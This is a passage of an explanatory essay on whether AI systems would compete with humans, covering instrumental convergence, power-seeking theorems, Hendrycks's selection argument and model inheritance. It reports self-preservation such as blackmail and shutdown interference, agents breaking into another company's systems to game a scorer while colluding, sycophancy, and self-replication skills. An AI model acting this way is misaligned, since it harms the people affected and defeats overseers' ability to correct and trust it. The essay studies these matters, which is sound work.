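The arguments above treat intelligence as a single quantity, which Kelly denies. He points out that a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, yet nobody would call squirrels more intelligent than humans. Minds combine many abilities in different proportions, and he thinks engineers will face trade-offs among them. Machines as a group can run faster, lift more and cut better than people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects AI to produce many strange new kinds of mind, none of them better than ours in every respect.

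Kelly may well be right about the squirrel, but a successor would have to surpass people only at the tasks that human control depends on. Chalmers likewise restated his argument in terms of two specific abilities instead of a single scale. The first, such as programming, helps to create systems with more of the same ability. The second, such as scientific reasoning or making weapons, is one that people care about and that tends to improve along with the first. If machines surpass people at programming and keep improving themselves, the second ability should grow too. Whether the two rise together is a question of fact, and Chalmers thought it more plausible for science than for happiness. The trade-offs Kelly describes are real, but a company can run several specialised systems together instead of relying on one machine to do everything.

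Kelly also asks why human intelligence could not already be the maximum. In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles argues for a version of this claim: once language and shared ideas held large groups together, natural selection stopped rewarding greater intelligence, so no species anywhere will evolve to be much cleverer than we are. Even if he is right, this explains only why natural selection stopped where it did. Engineers can continue for other reasons, and Miles himself is worried about advanced AI. Food supplies and the width of the birth canal also limit the size of human brains, but neither limits how intelligent other physical systems can be.

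The game of Go provides direct evidence that ability can exceed the human level, at least in one activity. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero entirely on games against itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the earlier AlphaGo program that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best human players.

Kelly's better point about speed is that thinking alone does not cure cancer. Cells take time to grow, and physicists need colliders as well as ideas. Suppose a research project spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would only double the pace. A very intelligent machine might design better experiments or run many at once, but it would still have to wait for results. This limits how quickly a superintelligence could transform medicine or industry. The limit protects us less in areas such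 as programming and persuasion, where results come quickly.

### What AI results have settled

Evidence that engineers can build machines capable of skilled intellectual work no longer has to come from animals such as octopuses. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a human expert. For a leading model released in early 2025, the estimate was about an hour. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model tested in March. In 2017, Kelly could find no evidence that AI performance was growing exponentially, but on this measure it has now been doing so for several years.

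However, the measure is narrow, since most of the tasks involve software. Success half the time is also a low standard for many jobs, and METR considers its figures above 16 hours unreliable. Nobody has yet demonstrated a superintelligence, and we can't tell from these results whether improvement will get harder beyond the human level, as it does in Chalmers's shrinking series.

In Go and programming, a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded, so a system can practise millions of times without a teacher. This may explain part of the progress. Success in running a government or treating a chronic illness can't be checked so quickly, and machines that outperformed the best people at those tasks would be much stronger evidence for the first premise.

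## Would a machine that never evolved want to compete with us?

The successor argument's third premise, that the machines would compete with humans, is about what the machines would want, not whether they could win. Several well-known scientists see no reason to expect machines to want to compete. They say humans are competitive because of natural selection, which did not make computers.

### Intelligence without ambition

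Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, which has to come from somewhere else. He argued in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* that human reasoning comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is inherently competitive. A designed machine need not have those goals. Pinker's example is the shmoo, a creature in an old American comic strip that uses its considerable ingenuity to barbecue itself for people to eat. In a passage quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he complained that people who fear AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

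The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made much the same case in the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argue that intelligence helps an animal survive, as horns and claws do, but doesn't create a drive to dominate. They point to other intelligent animals such as female Asian elephants, which live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans, which live largely alone. Males of both species sometimes fight over females, which suggests to Zador and LeCun that testosterone has more to do with dominance than intelligence does.

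Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection gave animals the drive to survive and gave some of them the drive to dominate.
2. Intelligence does not produce these drives by itself.
3. Natural selection did not produce AI systems.
4. So there is no reason to expect AI systems to have these drives.

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* adds that a highly intelligent machine might have no aims and do nothing. An essay in Persuasion rejects the idea that AI systems will spontaneously develop their own goals. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, called the fear that machines will rise up and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense" in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026). However, he takes the risks of AI agents, which can act as well as talk, more seriously than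 those of chatbots.

The premises are mostly sound. Bostrom accepts the one about intelligence, since he holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. But the conclusion may not follow, because such drives could arise without natural selection, just as engineers can build wings.

The argument also groups survival with dominance, although its own examples include animals that want to survive without wanting to dominate. A female elephant may care little about rank, but she will still run from a fire. High rank is useful only in certain kinds of society, while staying alive is useful for almost anything an animal might do, and it might be just as useful to a machine.

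### Fetching the coffee

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any system with a goal would tend to protect itself, because it cannot achieve the goal if it stops running. Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives his list of widely useful means as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

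A chess program protects its king although nobody gave it a fear of death, because losing the king means losing the game. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of Atari video games, where avoiding a virtual death helps a program whether its goal is to finish the game or only to explore.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Suppose an office robot scores 1 if a cup of coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and somebody has a 10% chance of switching it off on the way. If the robot ignores the switch, its expected score is 0.9. If it stops to disable the switch, the delay adds a 1% chance of failure, so its expected score is 0.99. A robot that simply maximises its score will therefore disable the switch, even if it doesn't fear death or care about existing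 after the coffee has arrived.

The gain from disabling the switch is only 0.09, so a robot that lost 0.1 for tampering would leave it alone. But the designers would have to define tampering well, since a robot that loses points for cutting the wire could still lock the kitchen door. A robot also has no further reason to stay on after delivering a single cup, unless its orders are to keep the office supplied with coffee.

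Russell's proposed remedy is to make the robot uncertain about its goal. In 2017 he, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this uncertainty can reverse the incentive. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner would value the coffee at 1, and a 40% chance that she would value it at −1 because it would keep her awake. If the robot disables the switch and delivers the coffee anyway, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it leaves the switch working, and she presses it only when she doesn't want coffee, the expected value is 0.6, so the robot does better by letting her stop it. This works only while the owner knows what she wants and the robot remains unsure, since a robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing from her judgment.

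Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks this reasoning misdescribes intelligence. She told Quanta Magazine (*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, 2026) that if you ask a person for a cup of coffee, they don't start by accumulating all the world's resources and making sure nobody can interfere. She is right about people, but they also care about colleagues, the law and getting home on time, while the robot in the example cares only about coffee.

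Natural selection gave humans sympathy, shame and a dislike of cheats along with their ambition, and upbringing develops all of these. If a machine lacks our drive to dominate because it never evolved, it also lacks our sympathy, unless its makers supply it. Critics who say that we project human vices onto machines should also be careful not to assume that machines will have human restraint.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo raises a deeper objection, that nothing can care about its survival unless it has something like a body, with parts that depend on each other and would fall apart without constant upkeep. A living cell meets this condition, but a chatbot doesn't, because nothing it writes affects whether it continues to exist. On this view, self-preservation can't arise as a means to some other goal, because anything that truly cares about a goal must already care about surviving.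 A robot that cared in this way would make a poor servant, and Di Paolo says it would probably refuse to go to Mars. He may be right about what caring requires, but a chess program protects its king without caring about anything, and the office robot could disable its switch without caring either.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

This reasoning rested on examples for a long time, until *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) turned part of it into a theorem. The paper models agents in a simplified world with a fixed number of possible situations, called states. At each step the agent chooses an action that takes it to a new state, and each state gives it a reward. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time.

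Suppose a robot can switch itself off for good, or stay on and settle permanently in one of three rooms. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways, and being off gets the highest reward in only 6. In the other 18, or three quarters of the assignments, an optimal robot stays on. With 99 rooms instead of three, it would stay on in 99% of the assignments. Staying on is usually optimal because most of the outcomes require it, not because being off is bad in itself.

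Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a given state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible rewards. If each reward in the example is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of three rooms gives 0.75 on average, and being off gives 0.5. So the robot has more power while it is on.

The theorem covers much more complicated worlds. Suppose any set of rewards is shuffled among the states in every possible way. If the futures one action leads to include a copy of the futures another leads to, the first action is optimal for at least as many of the shuffles as the second. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthened the result for one small world from at least half of the shuffles to at least three quarters. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice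 for Pac-Man.

The proof does not rely on evolution, so it counters the claim that only an evolved creature could have a reason to avoid being switched off. However, its assumptions are strong. The agent must calculate the best course of action without error, which no trained network does. The theorem also gives every shuffle equal weight, including rewards that no engineer would choose. And it concerns only keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they did not prove it.

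### From useful to likely

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorem falls far short of showing that a catastrophe would follow. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The usefulness of power to an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, let alone pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

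He also shows that the argument from counting states is fragile. He replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 12 states and the rest of the world has three rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 12 of every 15 cases, so an optimal agent goes there 80% of the time. Engineers could then make almost any agent harmless by offering it Dreamland. If this seems absurd, because a sensible agent would see little difference between one way of doing nothing and twelve, then counting states was always a poor way to predict what agents would do.

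Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the rewards it actually has. An agent that values being off at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will switch itself off, even though most ways of shuffling those values would have kept it running. The shuffles are informative only if training picks an agent's goals more or less at random. Engineers do not try to pick goals at random, although they cannot choose a network's goals precisely either.

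The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumed, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's goals would be random. Given a single choice between two certain outcomes, such a machine would be as likely to prefer one as the other. Over a longer series of choices, Gallow found that it would lean toward choices that leave less to luck, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that give it more options later. The last two biases support part of Bostrom's case. But Gallow found no general bias toward the rest of Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concluded that the three biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argued that disempowering humans could reduce the machine's options, because it would leave fewer agents to deal with.

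*The Veto Variable* replies that the incentive does not depend on which goals are common. If people can halt an agent's ongoing project, that ability is a disadvantage to the agent, whatever the project is. But the paper concedes that knowing an incentive's direction without its size is not enough to make a prediction. In the office robot's case, the incentive was worth 0.09 of a cup of coffee, and a small penalty outweighed it.

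Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may be little help in predicting behaviour, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. A large army gives more power than a large library to someone who wants territory, but less to someone who wants to cure a disease. Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, whose behaviour is easier to predict. A superintelligence is the most plausible example of such an agent, so the exception covers the case that matters most to the successor argument.

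Thorstad and Gallow have shown that we cannot conclude from the mathematics alone that machines would compete with us. The critics from psychology and neuroscience cannot establish that machines would not compete, either, because the outcome depends on the goals and scruples that machines acquire in training.

### Motives learned from people

Zador and LeCun wrote in 2019, a few years before today's chatbots appeared. Although these chatbots did not evolve, they are trained on text written by people who did. That text covers love, rivalry and the fear of death, as well as robots that refuse to let anyone switch them off. It also includes a great deal about HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Zador and LeCun give as an example of misleading fiction. A language model could therefore pick up evolved human motives by imitation, or at least learn to behave as if it had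 them.

A machine could pick up human restraint in the same way. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is Russell's example of a badly specified goal. The model refused, replying that its purpose was to save lives. This suggests that current systems interpret instructions far more sensibly than the single-minded machines of the early thought experiments. Pinker goes further, arguing that interpreting people's intentions correctly is part of intelligence, so a machine brilliant enough to take over the world would not misunderstand an order. But Thorstad tested only how a model responds to an imaginary case, and it may act differently in the middle of a long task.

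There is some evidence that AI models also pick up the less welcome human motives. Fortune (2026) described a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which AI models acted to protect other models from being shut down. They did so more often when they knew that other models were present. The researchers thought the models might have copied the human instinct to protect loved ones and even strangers, though they also considered a general aversion to harming other agents as an explanation.

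Imitation is probably not the whole explanation, because further training also changes what models say and do. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites questionnaires that Ethan Perez and colleagues gave to language models. Larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and models with more training on human ratings expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. The same paper warns that a model's choice to stay on in a test does not show that it has a self-preservation motive.

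If a machine only imitates self-preservation, its behaviour may change as soon as someone changes the scenario it is given. That should make it easier to correct than an animal with a real instinct. But Mitchell, who regards current systems as role-players, told Quanta Magazine that they could still do catastrophic damage while playing a role if they have access to your bank account.

### Models that face shutdown

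In a lecture in London in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that learned researchers were about to replace it and copied itself to another server. He took this as evidence that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine traced the story to transcripts from the testing group Apollo Research. The researchers had told the model that its goal was to promote renewable energy, that it should achieve this goal "at all cost", and that nothing else mattered. The model then received a company email saying that it was being replaced because the company no longer wanted that goal pursued, and explaining how it might copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's published description of Claude 4. The test shows a model reasoning from an end to a means, as the office robot does, after people had told it to put that end above everything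 else.

Anthropic's June 2025 study is harder to explain in this way. Its researchers placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm, each as an agent controlling a company email account. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

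When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict with the company's goals, the models behaved properly. When the models faced replacement by one that would pursue the same goal, nearly all of them still misbehaved in some runs. An agent that cared only about its assigned goal would have had no reason to mind, so this result looks more like self-preservation, whether the models had learned it from human stories or from something else.

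The scenario was artificial, however, and the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only about 7% of runs where it wrote that it was probably in a test. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, which is still unacceptably high.

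Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in 2025. It gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they could finish. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instructions about shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was told to allow it.

A Google DeepMind team examined the same test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They read the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it worked and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they told it explicitly that complying with a shutdown took priority over the maths, it stopped resisting. That result counts against a general drive to survive, which one clarifying sentence should not remove. It fits the coffee example well, since the shutdown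 would have kept the model from finishing its job.

Ambiguity may not explain every case. In a later paper, Palisade reported that several models still sometimes interfered when explicitly instructed not to. How often they did so depended on how clearly the instruction was worded and whether the prompt evoked self-preservation. One would expect this sensitivity if the models were partly playing a role they had learned from people.

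### What the agents of July 2026 were after

All of these were staged tests in which the researchers had written the threat. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked to. OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' reasoning, who published their conclusions in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

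The agents did not appear to be trying to survive. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 showed an interest in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help their fellow agents. METR did not list survival as a motive. AI systems classified the motives, and METR's staff did not have time to check the results in detail, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

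Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts or end their runs early, because the results would help the others. One weighed what it would lose and reasoned, "Sacrifice rational." Biologists would explain such behaviour in animals by kin selection, as when a worker bee dies defending a hive full of her relatives. These agents had no history of kin selection, so evidently they did not need one to cooperate with each other or to compete with outsiders.

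Part of this supports Pinker, Zador and LeCun, since the agents showed no sign of wanting to dominate anybody. But that is limited comfort, because the agents still competed with people for control of another company's systems when they entered them and used what they found there in pursuit of a test score. Pinker argues that a brilliant machine would know what its makers meant, and these agents seem to have known. METR found that they often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and that some expressed ethical doubts, which very rarely changed what they did.

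It is much less clear how far such behaviour would go. Most of the agents leading the attack stopped when their runs ended abruptly, probably because of an outside process, and Hugging Face later locked out the rest. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or how their training had produced the behaviour. The agents did carry out an intrusion they found useful, but this does not show that agents that pursue some power would pursue enough to disempower humanity, which is the further step Thorstad questions.

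## Will natural selection act on AI systems anyway?

Pinker, Zador and LeCun argue that machines lack our competitive drives because machines did not evolve by natural selection. But selection could start acting on AI systems, since companies build many of them, copy the ones that do well and drop the rest. Machines could then acquire competitive traits that no engineer wanted, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics.

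Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made the fullest case for this. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, and his argument has four steps:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection can act on them.
2. Competition between companies and between states makes that selection strong.
3. Selection tends to favour selfish traits.
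4. The mechanisms that produce altruism in nature would not reliably extend to humans.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and that people could lose control of their future to these agents. This could happen even if no developer wants it. Some developers may succeed in building machines that care about people, but he expects others to build less caring ones that spread faster. If he is right, aligning one company's AI would not be enough to prevent this.

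### Variation, heredity and competition

Hendrycks expects variation because there will be many AI systems rather than a single all-powerful one, as armies, advertisers and households want different things and will adapt a general model to suit themselves. For heredity, he points out that developers copy existing systems, modify them or train new ones to imitate them, and that even a model trained from scratch reuses older designs and data. Reproductive success differs because customers adopt some systems and abandon others.

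His example of this kind of evolution outside biology is the web browser. Microsoft prevented people from removing Internet Explorer from their computers, but they switched to faster and more reliable browsers anyway, and the final version of Internet Explorer came out in 2022. Microsoft's replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even to a competing browser.

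To show how competition would add pressure, Hendrycks imagines a company that at first checks everything its AI writes. After months without a mistake, it stops, because checking is slow and expensive. Later it gives the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do the same lose business to those that agree. Some firms also replace an instruction not to break the law with an instruction not to get caught. If breaking the law undetected would be profitable in one deal out of 50, the two kinds of AI behave identically in the other 49. The kind told not to get caught earns more overall, so firms that look only at earnings will copy it.

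He argues that competition already erodes safety, and as evidence he compares today's systems with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that its engineers could read. Neural networks can do far more, but their makers understand them much less. This history shows that people will give up a good deal of understanding for performance. It is weaker evidence that competition is the cause, since a developer with no rivals might have made the same choice.

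Hendrycks allows that his second step could fail. There would be little competition, and so little selection, if one careful laboratory supplied the whole world with AI, which he thinks is highly improbable, or if governments and companies coordinated on an unprecedented scale.

### Selfish without meaning to be

The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, first infects an ant and makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to swallow it. The fluke has no intentions, but Hendrycks calls its behaviour selfish because it spreads the fluke's genes at the ant's expense. In the same sense, he says, an AI behaves selfishly if what it does helps its own information, such as its code or learned habits, to spread at the expense of people. By this standard, an AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless has often acted selfishly, whatever its goals. *An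 Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with colleagues, adds the example of an AI that helps people develop more intelligent but less understandable AIs, since this reduces human control.

This definition avoids the dispute about whether a chatbot can want to survive, but it is very broad. Farmers bought more combine harvesters because the machines replaced labourers, so a harvester is selfish in much the same sense, though nobody expects it to seek power. The claim that selection will favour selfish AI is therefore easy to defend if "selfish" includes ordinary automation, but much harder if it means deceiving people, resisting shutdown and seeking power.

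Hendrycks gives separate reasons to expect these more dangerous traits, none of which requires the AI to plan. An AI that only appears useful may attract as many customers as a useful one if they can't tell the difference. A company that has to cut costs will switch off an AI it can easily do without before one its daily operations depend on, so systems that are difficult to remove will tend to remain. An agent that gains influence and resources will usually be better at its owner's tasks, which gives the owner a reason to keep it.

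### Why animals' altruism might not reach us

Animals also help one another, sometimes even when it greatly harms the helper. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed. Natural selection might produce helpful machines too, so Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain why animals help one another.

One is reciprocity. Let *c* be what it costs to help someone, *b* the value of the favour they might do in return, and *p* the chance that they will do it. Helping pays if

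*pb* > *c*

If helping uses 1 unit of resources and the returned favour provides 5, helping is worthwhile whenever the chance of getting the favour back is above 20%. But if humans could offer a far more capable AI only favours worth 0.5 units, helping us would not be worthwhile even if we always returned the favour. A good reputation has the same limit, because it is valuable only among those whose help is worth having. Hendrycks observes that people rarely cooperate with ravens, for the same reason.

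Kin selection would, if anything, make AIs favour each other over humans. Hendrycks remarks that we are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. Selection between groups is no more likely to make AIs treat humans well. A tribe whose members make sacrifices for each other may defeat one whose members don't, but AIs would gain by including humans in their group only while humans contributed something. Animals that cooperate within a group can also be violent to outsiders, as chimpanzees are when they attack other troops.

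He also considers whether intelligent machines would reason their way to morality. That would protect us only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for humans, and the machines act on them. He thinks any of these may be true but that betting humanity's future on all three would be folly.

The argument about reciprocity is persuasive for a distant future in which machines can run their own mines and power stations, but AI systems still need people, as Butler's machines did. Boudry and Friederich point out that people can also select directly for docility. Hendrycks puts more hope in well-designed training rewards, something like an artificial conscience, and institutions.

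### The Price equation

The third step depends on whether selfish AI systems really do leave more copies, and the fourth on whether anything counteracts that. In 1970 the American scientist George Price published an equation that separates these two influences:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is how much of a trait an individual has, and *w* is the number of copies it leaves. A bar means the population average and Δ means change, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of their averages, and it is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The last term is the average difference between originals and their copies, weighted by the number of copies each original leaves.

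Three AI assistants might start out equally common but flatter their users to different degrees. Users like flattery, so companies would make more copies of the assistants that flatter more.

| Assistant | Replies that flatter (*z*) | Copies per original (*w*) | *w* × *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.5 | 5 |
| B | 30% | 1 | 30 |
| C | 50% | 1.5 | 75 |

The average of *w* is 1 and the average of *z* is 30. The average of *w* × *z* is 110/3, or 36.7, so the covariance is 36.7 − 30 = 6.7. If every copy is identical to its original, the last term is zero and average flattery rises from 30% to 36.7% in one generation, even though no assistant has changed.

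Suppose the developers now cut flattery by 10 points in each assistant before copying it. The last term becomes −10, and the total change is 6.7 − 10 = −3.3, so average flattery falls to 26.7%. Selection still adds 6.7 points, so the developers have to cut at least that much to keep the average from rising.

One effort of this kind is not enough. After that round, assistant C accounts for half of all copies. If the developers then relax this effort and the copying rates stay the same, the average rises to 31.4% in the next generation, higher than its starting value.

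The equation also shows why heredity is necessary. If every copy flattered in 30% of its replies, whatever its original did, copies of A would flatter 20 percentage points more often than A, and copies of C 20 points less often than C. The last term would then be −6.7, which cancels the covariance.

Hendrycks cites the equation because nothing in it refers to biology. But it holds whatever the numbers are, so we can't use it to work out what they are. If companies had copied the least flattering assistant at the highest rate, average flattery would have fallen to 23.3% without any correction by the developers. To apply the argument to actual AI systems, we need to know what they inherit, which of them people copy, and how much developers correct them.

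### What one model passes to another

Heredity is the best supported of the three conditions. A company can copy a model's parameters exactly, which no animal can do with its brain. Traits also pass between different models through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar routine practice, in which the company trains ChatGPT's models partly on good answers written by humans or by existing models. Distillation can also happen between companies, as in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by its own models, to train smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had built. Bacteria can similarly pick up genes from other species.

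In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found a stranger kind of inheritance, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended their experiments. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and train a student model on 10,000 of the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes picks cats too, even though the answers it was trained on contained only numbers.

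If a fondness for cats can pass through a list of numbers, perhaps a tendency to deceive could too, and inspecting the training data would not reveal it. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained students with LoRA, a method that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. It was weak when the addition was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

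The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. A small Alibaba model called Qwen normally mentioned wolves in about 9% of its answers to such questions. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in up to 50% of answers if the conversation opened with the same instructions as in training, which identified it as Qwen. With no opening instructions, the figure never rose much above 13%. Training under instructions that called it ChatGPT raised the figure to 98%, but the preference vanished when the instructions called it Qwen again.

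The small open models may not be typical, because Cloud's team had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not publish how it trains models for customers. Still, hidden inheritance looks too unreliable to support much of the argument. The argument doesn't depend on it, because ordinary copying and imitation already meet the condition.

### What users reward

The clearest case of users favouring a bad trait began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days later.

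OpenAI said the update had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this probably pushed the model toward flattery. Together with other changes, it also weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In terms of the Price equation, OpenAI had both strengthened selection and weakened the correction.

The comparison with natural selection is loose at this stage, since a reply that earns a thumbs-up does not leave offspring. It fits the next stage better. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and measures how they respond. These users seemed to like the flattering version. Some of the company's expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it to everyone because of the users' response.

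OpenAI reversed that decision within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it used feedback, and it later added tests for flattery. The episode supports Hendrycks's claim that flattery can spread because people reward it, but it also shows that developers can notice and respond. They were helped by the fact that millions of people could see the flattery for themselves, and a subtler fault might have lasted much longer.

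### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In 2023 Hendrycks predicted that an AI could improve its chances of survival by making people depend on it for their wellbeing, so that switching it off would hurt them. Something close to this happened in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users complained bitterly, and some mourned the old model as a friend. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much people cared about GPT-4o, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*.

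*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign and found emotional attachment in 27% of them. Others had practical reasons, having spent a long time building their work around the model's habits. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified about 11% of roughly 57,000 posts as concerned with collective action. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher who considers this attachment itself a safety problem, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

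GPT-4o did not survive for long, however. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Supporters called this figure misleading because ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and free users could not choose GPT-4o. Around thirty of them held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters. In October their main petition had 23,930 signatures, according to ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), but OpenAI had not changed its decision. Some supporters now ask only that the company not delete the model.

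People's attachment therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. Nobody has shown that the model was trying to achieve this, and Hendrycks's definition doesn't require it. I think OpenAI's plans for the model's successor are more important evidence. Engadget reported that while restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI also set out to make GPT-5 "warmer". The company could retire a model and still copy the trait that people had fought to keep, just as Microsoft gave up its own browser technology and adopted Chrome's.

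### Copying without people

In all these cases, people did the copying. An AI that could copy itself onto other computers, and pay for them, could spread even if everyone wanted it gone. The developers' correction would then drop out of the Price equation, and the systems best at getting computers and avoiding deletion would leave the most copies.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks the skills an AI system would need to copy itself. Its tests, called RepliBench, cover four stages: obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining computing power, installing the model there, and staying there. The tasks include passing the identity checks that banks require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

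That is fast progress, but the tests simplify what an AI would have to do on the real internet. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and had trouble installing copies and keeping them running. They would also have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute does not claim that a model able to do each task separately could complete the full sequence. It thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had no evidence that any had tried to copy itself without being told to.

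Those results cover models released up to October 2025. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the figures are better evidence of the trend than of what the newest systems can do.

### How strong is the selection, and what does it favour?

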